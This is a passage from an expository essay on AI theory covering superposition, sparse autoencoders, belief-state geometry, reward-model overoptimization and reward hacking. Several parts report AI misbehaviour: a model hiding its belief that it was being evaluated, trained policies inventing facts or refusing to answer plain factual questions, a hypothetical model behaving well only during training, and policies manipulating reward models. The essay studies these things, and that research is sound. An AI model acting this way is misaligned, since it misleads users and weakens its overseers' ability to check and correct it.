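Each column of the matrix W is the direction that stores one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of adjustable constants, and the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training lowers the squared error of the output, with more weight on important features. Each feature is absent (zero) with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

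When the model has two dimensions for five features, it stores more of them as sparsity increases. When every feature is always present, it stores the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the rest. At 80% sparsity it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Two equally important features and one dimension are enough to show why. The model can store the first feature alone and always output the average value of the second. Or it can store the difference x₁ − x₂ and output ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is present, both outputs are exactly right, because the ReLU sets the negative value to zero. Errors occur only when both features are present. If each is present with probability p = 1 − S, the average squared error is p/3 − p²/4 for storing one feature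 and p²/3 for storing the difference.

| Chance that each feature is present | Error, one feature stored | Error, both stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Storing both features is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and relative importance of the two features and found that the strategy changed abruptly, both in trained models and in their calculations. Researchers later used polygons from the same model to test SLT's predictions about phase transitions.

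The ReLU is essential. Without it, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Iᵢ is a feature's importance and Wᵢ its direction. The first sum falls as the model stores more features, and the second rises whenever two stored features overlap. Overlap costs so much that a linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, a negative overlap costs nothing as long as only one feature is present. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart and have a positive overlap of 0.31, which the model can cancel with a negative constant in b, although this also lowers the output for the feature that is present.

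Theorists have since used the model as physicists use theirs, to study scaling laws. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so errors from interference should halve when the width doubles, as in the width term of Liu and Gore's formula. In the 1,000-feature versions described in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), more frequent features tended to be better stored. Nearly every direction had a length close to 1 or 0, meaning that the model had either stored the feature or dropped it. Changing the weight decay changed how many features it stored.

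Elhage and colleagues thought the neat shapes might be partly specific to the toy model, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition explains the mixed neurons, interpretability researchers should look for directions instead of neurons. The pentagon suggests that these directions could be found. At 90% sparsity, about 80% of the inputs that contain any of the five features contain exactly one, so most points of internal activity lie on five rays from the origin. Someone who saw only the points could work out the directions.

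A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained on the internal activity of a real model. It approximates each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a list much longer than the number of dimensions in the activity. Training penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many directions at once. Researchers call these directions latents and hope that each corresponds to a feature.

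Early SAE reconstructions were poor. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), when a reconstruction replaced a language model's activations at a single layer, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on the internal activity of the language model Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 examples, and tested them on 3,850 prompts. Some were harmful requests disguised with tricks that had not appeared in training. Others only looked harmful, such as a prompt that quoted a dangerous request and asked for synonyms of its key words.

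The simplest detector was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity with weights fitted to the labelled examples. It was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A single SAE latent could not fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it had only the SAE's reconstruction, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

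SAEs did help the team find a flaw in their data. The harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a detector could have relied on that. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods matched SAEs on this kind of task too. A companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong alternative to compare them with.

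The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority after these results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's wider move from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

Other laboratories still use SAEs. In the discussion of *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC suggested that the toy models of superposition had been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading laboratory used variants of SAEs in production. LawrenceC added that the useful results had not come from the later, more mathematical work on how networks compute with features in superposition. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) also calls SAEs a valuable tool.

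### Translating activity into text

Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless changed its main goal. It had long tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that this had proved difficult and that the team now favoured work likely to help safety within 18 months. The work is urgent partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more.

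Lindsey says that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn a snapshot of internal activity into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training brings the rebuilt snapshot closer to the original.

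An SAE expresses activity as a list of latents that researchers still have to interpret, whereas this method produces sentences. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. But the training directly favours only descriptions from which the second copy can rebuild the activity, whether or not they are readable or true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic now runs monitors built on tools of this kind in production, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

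### Mixed neurons reconsidered

By late 2026 some researchers also doubted that superposition explained mixed neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata published by the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examines the image classifier InceptionV1. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found the original example of superposition there in 2019, when a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Superposition would require later neurons to recover the car feature from that combination, but Cammarata now finds that none do.

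Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly easy to interpret. Cammarata found that the smaller networks used broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. Superposition implies that a network short of neurons will instead combine unrelated features.

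Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function in each direction of their activity, and another 7% have two related functions. By contrast, in 2023 the median neuron in a small language model scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability scale. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated functions can be explained by how they developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

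Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports the hypothesis with evidence that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that in one of the companion paper's tests, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity raised the loss by only 2.9%. Testingthewaters regrets that nobody outside the leading laboratories can check whether this holds for those laboratories' unpublished designs.

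Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

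These results weaken the case for superposition as an explanation of mixed neurons, but they don't show that networks have as many dimensions as features. The Llama model has about 459,000 of these neurons, which all add their output to a shared list of 4,096 numbers. If even a tenth of them represent different things, that list holds more features than it has dimensions, which is superposition as Elhage and colleagues define it.

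### How much a definition of "feature" would help

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and found problems with all of them:

- Any function of the input. This would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat".
- Any property that people can understand. This would exclude discoveries that people do not yet understand, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps a model predict how proteins fold.
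- Any property to which a sufficiently large network reliably devotes a neuron. They preferred this one, although they admitted that it was slightly circular.

They also thought it important not to commit to a definition too early. Four years later there is still no agreed definition, and Simon and colleagues list the problem among the open questions of learning mechanics. Cammarata's image classifiers also pose a problem for the third definition. If a car neuron is replaced by neurons for particular cars as the network grows, the list of features depends on the network's size, and it is hard to say what size is sufficient.

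The DeepMind result is hard to interpret because "feature" has no exact definition. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE worked properly and the probe combined many other concepts. Or Gemma may have the concept and the SAE missed it. Nobody can tell which without an independent standard for the model's true features, and Smith and colleagues are not sure that true features exist. The disagreement over neurons arises in a similar way, because people who count a neuron's jobs differently will get different percentages from the same network.

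But a definition would not by itself have made the SAEs work better. How accurately a detector flags harmful requests doesn't depend on the definition of "feature", and neither does how much an SAE degrades a model's predictions. Linear probes and written descriptions have been useful without an agreed definition. Starting from an observation therefore gave researchers tools within a few years, along with practical ways to compare them, but no way to tell whether an SAE had missed a feature or the feature had never been there.

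### What an ideal predictor has to know

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) started from a definition in computational mechanics, a theory first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. They could therefore check their results against a known answer.

Suppose a process with several hidden states generates a stream of tokens. At each step it emits a token and moves to another state, with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens has to work out which state the process is in. The observer's belief state is the list η of the probabilities that the tokens so far give to each hidden state. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. Seeing x changes the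 belief to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

This is Bayes' rule, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One of Shai and colleagues' examples is a process that cycles endlessly through three stages, producing a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point initially gives each stage a probability of one third.

| Tokens seen | 0 is next | 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next token is 1 |
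|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both before any tokens are seen and after the sequence 1, 0. But the beliefs in these two cases differ about later tokens. The next two tokens will both be 0 with probability 1/6 at the start, but they cannot both be 0 after 1, 0. An observer who remembered only the next-token forecast would lose information needed for later forecasts.

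This process allows only seven different beliefs, because the observer soon knows the stage for certain. Another process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C, and no sequence of tokens ever identifies the hidden state with certainty. Each belief is three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The update for token A shrinks the triangle to a smaller, distorted one inside it, and the updates for B and C shrink it to two others. After two tokens there are nine smaller triangles, and after ten there are 59,049. Repeating the updates for ever produces a fractal, a shape with similar detail at every scale.

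### A fractal inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict the next token of Mess3. They expected to find the fractal in its residual stream, the running list of numbers (64 in this model) that every layer reads and adds to. For every possible input sequence, they recorded this list, a, and calculated the correct belief, b. They then used linear regression to find the best fit of the form b ≈ Wa + c. The fitted values lay in a plane and closely reproduced the fractal.

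A regression on 64 numbers might produce a pattern by accident, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the transformer's predictions did. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, even though the shuffled beliefs still formed the same fractal.

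A second process was a harder test. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the process's state, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. The transformer could therefore have merged some of these beliefs without making its next-token predictions worse, but it kept them distinct. Distances between beliefs in the transformer's activity closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched the distances between next-token forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31). The whole arrangement appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activity of all the layers.

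The definition had specified an intricate shape before anyone looked for it, so the experiment could easily have failed. No one has yet put natural latents, which also have an exact definition, to a comparable test. The definition of belief states implies that a very good predictor must keep certain information, but not that a linear regression can read it. Rick Goldstein showed this by choosing a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear format is therefore an empirical finding about what gradient descent produces.

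### Beyond synthetic data

The processes in these experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas a modern language model has more than 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Keenan Pepper soon found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which read one token at a time, so it isn't specific to transformers. But those experiments used the same synthetic processes.

Shai and colleagues suggest that the theory explains an earlier finding about the board game Othello. Other researchers had trained a transformer on lists of moves and found a representation of the board inside it. In Othello the current board determines which continuations are possible, so it serves as the belief state. Explaining a known result is a less demanding test of the theory than predicting a fractal that nobody had looked for.

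Natural language is much harder because nobody knows its hidden process. Any stream of tokens can be described in terms of hidden states, but it may need infinitely many of them, and then nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for the regression. A belief about so many states would also need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a transformer would have to compress it. The theory doesn't yet predict which information the transformer would keep. The superposition model was built to study this kind of compression, where a network packs in more information than it has dimensions.

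The experiments show that the beliefs are present, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer uses them, or find the circuit that updates them when a new token arrives. Both would matter for alignment. If a chatbot's activity contained a belief about whether its user was mistaken, developers would still need to know whether that belief affected its answer.

Small transformers trained on known processes could help with the problem of features, because researchers can calculate what the network should represent and compare it with what an SAE finds. They would still have to decide what counts as a correct answer, because the belief states in Mess3 spread across a plane, whereas an SAE describes activations with a list of separate directions. Shai and colleagues do not expect belief states and features to match one to one, since a single belief state may involve several features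 and the same feature may occur in many belief states.

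## One problem in both styles: optimizing an imperfect reward

According to Goodhart's law, optimizing a proxy can do harm, but the law doesn't specify how much optimization is too much. Theorists of both styles have studied this question for the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. The reward model's score is the proxy, and the true reward is how good the answers really are. The chatbot in training is the policy, a general term for a rule that selects actions.

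### One reward model in place of the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a physics-style approach and measured a simplified system. Tracking the true reward would have required a huge number of human ratings, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters to stand in for it. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its labels. They then optimized a policy against each small model and scored the policy's answers with both that model and the gold model.

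They optimized in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

They measured how far optimization had moved the policy by its KL divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)],

where Q(x) is the probability of answer x at the start and P(x) is its probability now. If a policy used to give each of two answers half the time and now gives one of them 90% of the time, the KL is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

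Let d be the square root of the KL. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score, counted from its starting value, followed

R = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.5.

| Distance d | KL (nats) | True reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

R peaks where ln d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where ln d = α/β. Whatever the constants, the whole gain is therefore lost once the policy has moved e (about 2.7) times as far as the peak. Larger proxies had a lower β, while α hardly changed. In the example, lowering β to 0.4 would move the peak out to d = 4.5 and raise it to R = 1.8.

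For best-of-n sampling the law was R = d(α − βd), with different constants. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The law correctly predicted the new data. The evidence for the reinforcement learning law is weaker. They chose the logarithm after trying several other forms that fitted or extrapolated less well, and then checked that a curve fitted to the early part of a run matched the rest of the run.

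They also ruled out the simplest explanation of the fall, that the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. In that case, the gold score would rise by a fixed share of every proxy gain, or half of it if the gold score and the noise vary equally, and would never fall. Since it did fall, either the noise had a different distribution or the errors depended on the answers. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so that the proxy rewards length well beyond the point where it helps.

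### Tests on newer models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula to methods that train a policy on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL, but a quadratic in d fit the data about as well as the formula did. The data therefore support a rise and fall much more firmly than they support the logarithm.

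*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the design with small Qwen and Llama models, using the average of two eight-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. Between 41% and 66% of the final proxy gain had no matching gold gain. In one run this share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, whereas independent bell-curve noise would have kept it constant. The gold score levelled off but barely fell.

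A plateau doesn't contradict the earlier law. Wang and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL, as developers usually do. Gao and colleagues left this penalty out of most of their runs, and when they included it, it had an effect like stopping training early. In the example above, R stays within 5% of its peak while the KL rises from 4 to 13 nats, so a policy held in that range would appear to have reached a plateau. Wang and colleagues also attribute their plateau to the penalty, but their evidence is thin. A single run with a weaker penalty ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak, which is within the range of 0 to 0.10 for runs at the standard setting.

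Behaviour changed greatly even though the average stayed flat. One proxy gave high scores to confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97–100% of tests, up from 83–95%. The other gave high scores to the appearance of diligence, and policies trained on it left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

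Anyone who sets a KL limit from a published curve has to check that both use the same measure. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, reports that accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% early in training, while the logged KL stayed below 0.01. If that figure described whole answers drawn at random from the policy, Pinsker's inequality would limit the expected fall to about 8 percentage points. The software may have logged an average per token, which would make the KL of a whole answer far larger. With only 84 questions, chance may also account for part of the fall. Both possibilities weaken the apparent evidence that a low KL offers no protection.

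Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, combined the two styles by proving a theorem and then testing its form. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the limit on the KL, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The number of comparisons matters because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1, the two limits meet at a KL of about 12 nats, and above that, the theorem's bound on the gain stops rising.

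They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to four billion parameters. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score increased almost linearly with √(ln M), with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, a line in ln M fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(ln M), this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%. The tests selected or reweighted existing answers, and Aouad and colleagues leave training a policy to future work.

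The theorem also implies that the reinforcement learning formula must fail when d is small. With σ = 1, the gain can't exceed √2 times d, but with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula gives a larger gain whenever d is below 0.44. Gao and colleagues had already warned against using the formula near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The true reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that differs from the true reward by a constant ranks all answers correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Which of these happens depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour it rewards.

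### A definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching policies can improve the proxy while reducing the true reward. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable, and improving the proxy never reduces the true reward.

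One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't choose rooms at random. The kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy counts, so the proxy may favour one of two equally good plans, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one.

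This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans each room with probability 0.5. If the probability changes to 0.4 for the attic and 0.7 for the kitchen, the proxy falls from 1 to 0.9 and the true reward rises from 1.5 to 1.6. Changing both back to 0.5 would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, so the pair is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If we can adjust all these frequencies slightly and independently, some adjustment will raise expected reward under one reward function and lower it under the other, unless the two functions are equivalent (they rank all policies identically) or one is trivial (constant). These are therefore the only unhackable cases over the set of all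 stochastic policies. The same is true if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike has an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent nor trivial.

The definition is very strict. A proxy that is never wrong by more than 0.001 is hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies. Yet by Wentworth's 2ε argument, the policy that maximizes this proxy would be less than 0.002 worse than the best one. The definition also counts policies that training would never find, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its proxy gives no credit for that.

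The theorem doesn't cover a language model of fixed size either. It assumes that a policy's behaviour in each state can vary independently of its behaviour in the others, and for a language model every possible text is a state. There are far more texts than parameters, so changing the model's behaviour on one text changes it on others. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an unhackable proxy for such a model, but that is no reason to expect one.

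The definition is easier to satisfy when the set of policies is small. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to just two policies, the one that maximizes it and a trusted reference policy. If the maximizing policy scores higher than the reference policy on the repaired proxy, it does at least as well on the true reward.

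### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty can make an imperfect proxy safe. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X the error. The answer depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. The error is heavy-tailed if Pr(X > x) eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) Pr(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t.

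Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a huge score s to one useless answer, while other answers average zero. Training makes the policy give that answer with probability 10/s and otherwise leaves its behaviour unchanged. The average proxy score rises by 10 whatever s is. The KL divergence from the original policy depends on how likely the useless answer was before training.

| Score s of the glitch | New probability | KL if it began at 1/s³ | KL if it began at e^(−s) |
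|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, 1/s³, the KL divergence needed for the same proxy gain approaches zero as the glitches become more extreme. With the light tail, e^(−s), it stays at about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the proxy reward under the starting policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If true value is light-tailed, such a policy's gain in true value approaches zero as the KL does. They extend the proof to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text.

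"Catastrophic" here means that the policy ends up only about as good as it was at the start. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Each of Wang and colleagues' runs drew about 300,000 answers, so an answer with a probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly never have appeared unless training had first made it more likely by rewarding similar answers.

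If true value V and error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy provably grows without limit as the developers relax the penalty. This can fail if V and X are not independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of true value but are large only when true value is between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then mostly selects large errors, and the average true value stays at or below about 1.

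They also examined two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, the larger model's scores roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for a high-scoring text. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This suggests light tails, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

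If the tails are light, something else must explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the cause was dependence between reward error and answer quality, since the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily. One version is ln Σ P(x)²/Q(x). For the three heavy-tailed glitches in the table it gives 9.2, 13.8 and 18.4, so a more extreme glitch now receives a larger penalty. The paper's guarantees cover heavy tails lighter than 1/s³. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with deliberate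 attacks on the reward model, the new penalty kept proxy and gold scores closer together than the KL did.

### What an engineer could do with each result

An engineer could fit the law to a few short runs scored with a trusted measure of quality, then use it to predict where the true reward will peak and decide when to stop. The law can also help the engineer decide when to collect fresh ratings. If developers replace the reward model k times at equal distances, and α and β stay the same, the true reward increases by βd ln k. In the first example, using four reward models instead of one would raise the true reward at d = 7.4 from zero to 5.1. Gao and colleagues derived this result from simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

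The forecast is only as good as the measure of quality. A gold model that replaces human raters reproduces their mistakes, such as approving a robot hand that only appears to grasp a ball. An engineer who watched only the average gold score in Wang and colleagues' experiment would have missed the invented facts. Gao and colleagues also warn that their laws may stop holding once policies are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

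Skalse and colleagues' theorem doesn't show when to stop optimizing a proxy. It implies that engineers should limit the policies or the optimization rather than look for a simplified reward that is safe under any amount of optimization. A "hackable" proxy is not necessarily dangerous, because nearly every proxy is hackable in the theorem's sense, including excellent ones.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* gives engineers something to measure (the tail of the reward distribution) and a simple precaution (capping the reward). Capping is a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a moderate one. A light tail could also give engineers false confidence, since dependent errors can still make the true reward fall.

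The theorem also implies that the fitted law should fail when errors are heavy-tailed. The law treats true reward as a function of distance alone. With heavy-tailed errors, one policy could reach a KL of 7.4 nats by giving better answers throughout, while another reached a much smaller KL by producing a rare glitch, with no gain in true reward. If an engineer fitted the law before the glitch appeared and set the KL limit at the predicted peak, the limit would be too high to prevent the glitch. A jump in the proxy score with little change in KL would be a warning sign. No such failure appears in the experiments described here, so for now this is only a possible limit on where the law applies.

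### Philosophical criticism of the proxy argument

Philosophers have questioned the more general argument that optimizing any imperfect proxy must end badly. Neth criticizes the condition on which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell based their version, which requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Neth argues that this is too weak, because harm also requires that the features the proxy ignores can fall far enough, and too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. For example, the condition fails if the true utility of happiness and beauty follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, yet maximizing happiness alone would still sacrifice all the beauty.

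Neth's weakest replacement condition requires only that every best state keeps some ignored feature above its minimum. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy never reaches the best outcome, even when it improves on the starting point. In the earlier example, the best feasible state has a true utility of 6.64, while maximizing happiness alone gives 4.25, so measuring beauty as well could raise true utility by up to 2.4.

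Neth's most practical remedy is to stop optimizing the proxy when true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, but it assumes that an AI system will let people switch it off.

In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith examines the claim that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values would produce a worthless future. The usual argument is that the wrong values, like other proxies, agree with the right ones only among familiar options, so the option a powerful search selects should be no better, by the right values, than one picked at random. Carlsmith replies that the argument isn't conclusive, and that its supporters need to say much more about when and why the agreement fails.

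Carlsmith adds that the argument has no threshold below which a difference stops mattering. People's values also differ, so by this argument two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness would each have to regard the other's ideal future as worthless. Those who reject that conclusion need a further premise, such as that people's values would converge if they thought for long enough, and he notes that nobody has defended such a premise.

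The theorems supply part of what Carlsmith asks for. Kwa and colleagues also studied a search that accepts any option whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the average true value of the accepted options returns to that of a random option as the threshold rises, as the argument claims. If the errors are still independent but their tail is light enough, and true value has no upper limit, this average grows without limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives other conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing almost any fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe. Under these conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good results. Applying either result to the values of two people, or of a person and an AI system,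 would require knowing how their disagreements are distributed over options that nobody has yet considered.

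## Whether average-case theory can cover rare and unprecedented behaviour

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every million responses. If each dangerous answer adds 10 to the loss, the average loss rises by only 0.00001, which is too small a change to see with a formula that predicts the loss to within one per cent. Yet in a billion responses the chatbot gives about a thousand dangerous answers. Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem too, because a test of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of containing no dangerous answers. Testers would need about three million harmless responses in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million.

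The failure rate also depends on who writes the prompts. Suppose the chatbot answers dangerously only when a prompt has a particular combination of 20 features, each of which occurs independently in half of all prompts. The probability that an ordinary prompt has all 20 is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, but an attacker who knows the combination can trigger the failure every time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes a harder case, a model that detects whether it is still in training and behaves well only if it is. More capable systems may also do things that no existing system can do, which would leave no examples of that behaviour to average over.

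Average-case theory describes typical behaviour, whereas a worst-case theorem covers every input, or every system in some class. The argument for definition-finding is that only a claim about a whole class can cover cases that nobody has observed. Turing ruled out every possible machine D without examining any of them, and zero mutual information protects against eavesdropping methods that nobody has invented yet. The usual reply is that a theorem covers only the systems that meet its assumptions. An infra-Bayesian agent, for example, prepares for the worst distribution in its set of beliefs, but not for distributions outside that set.

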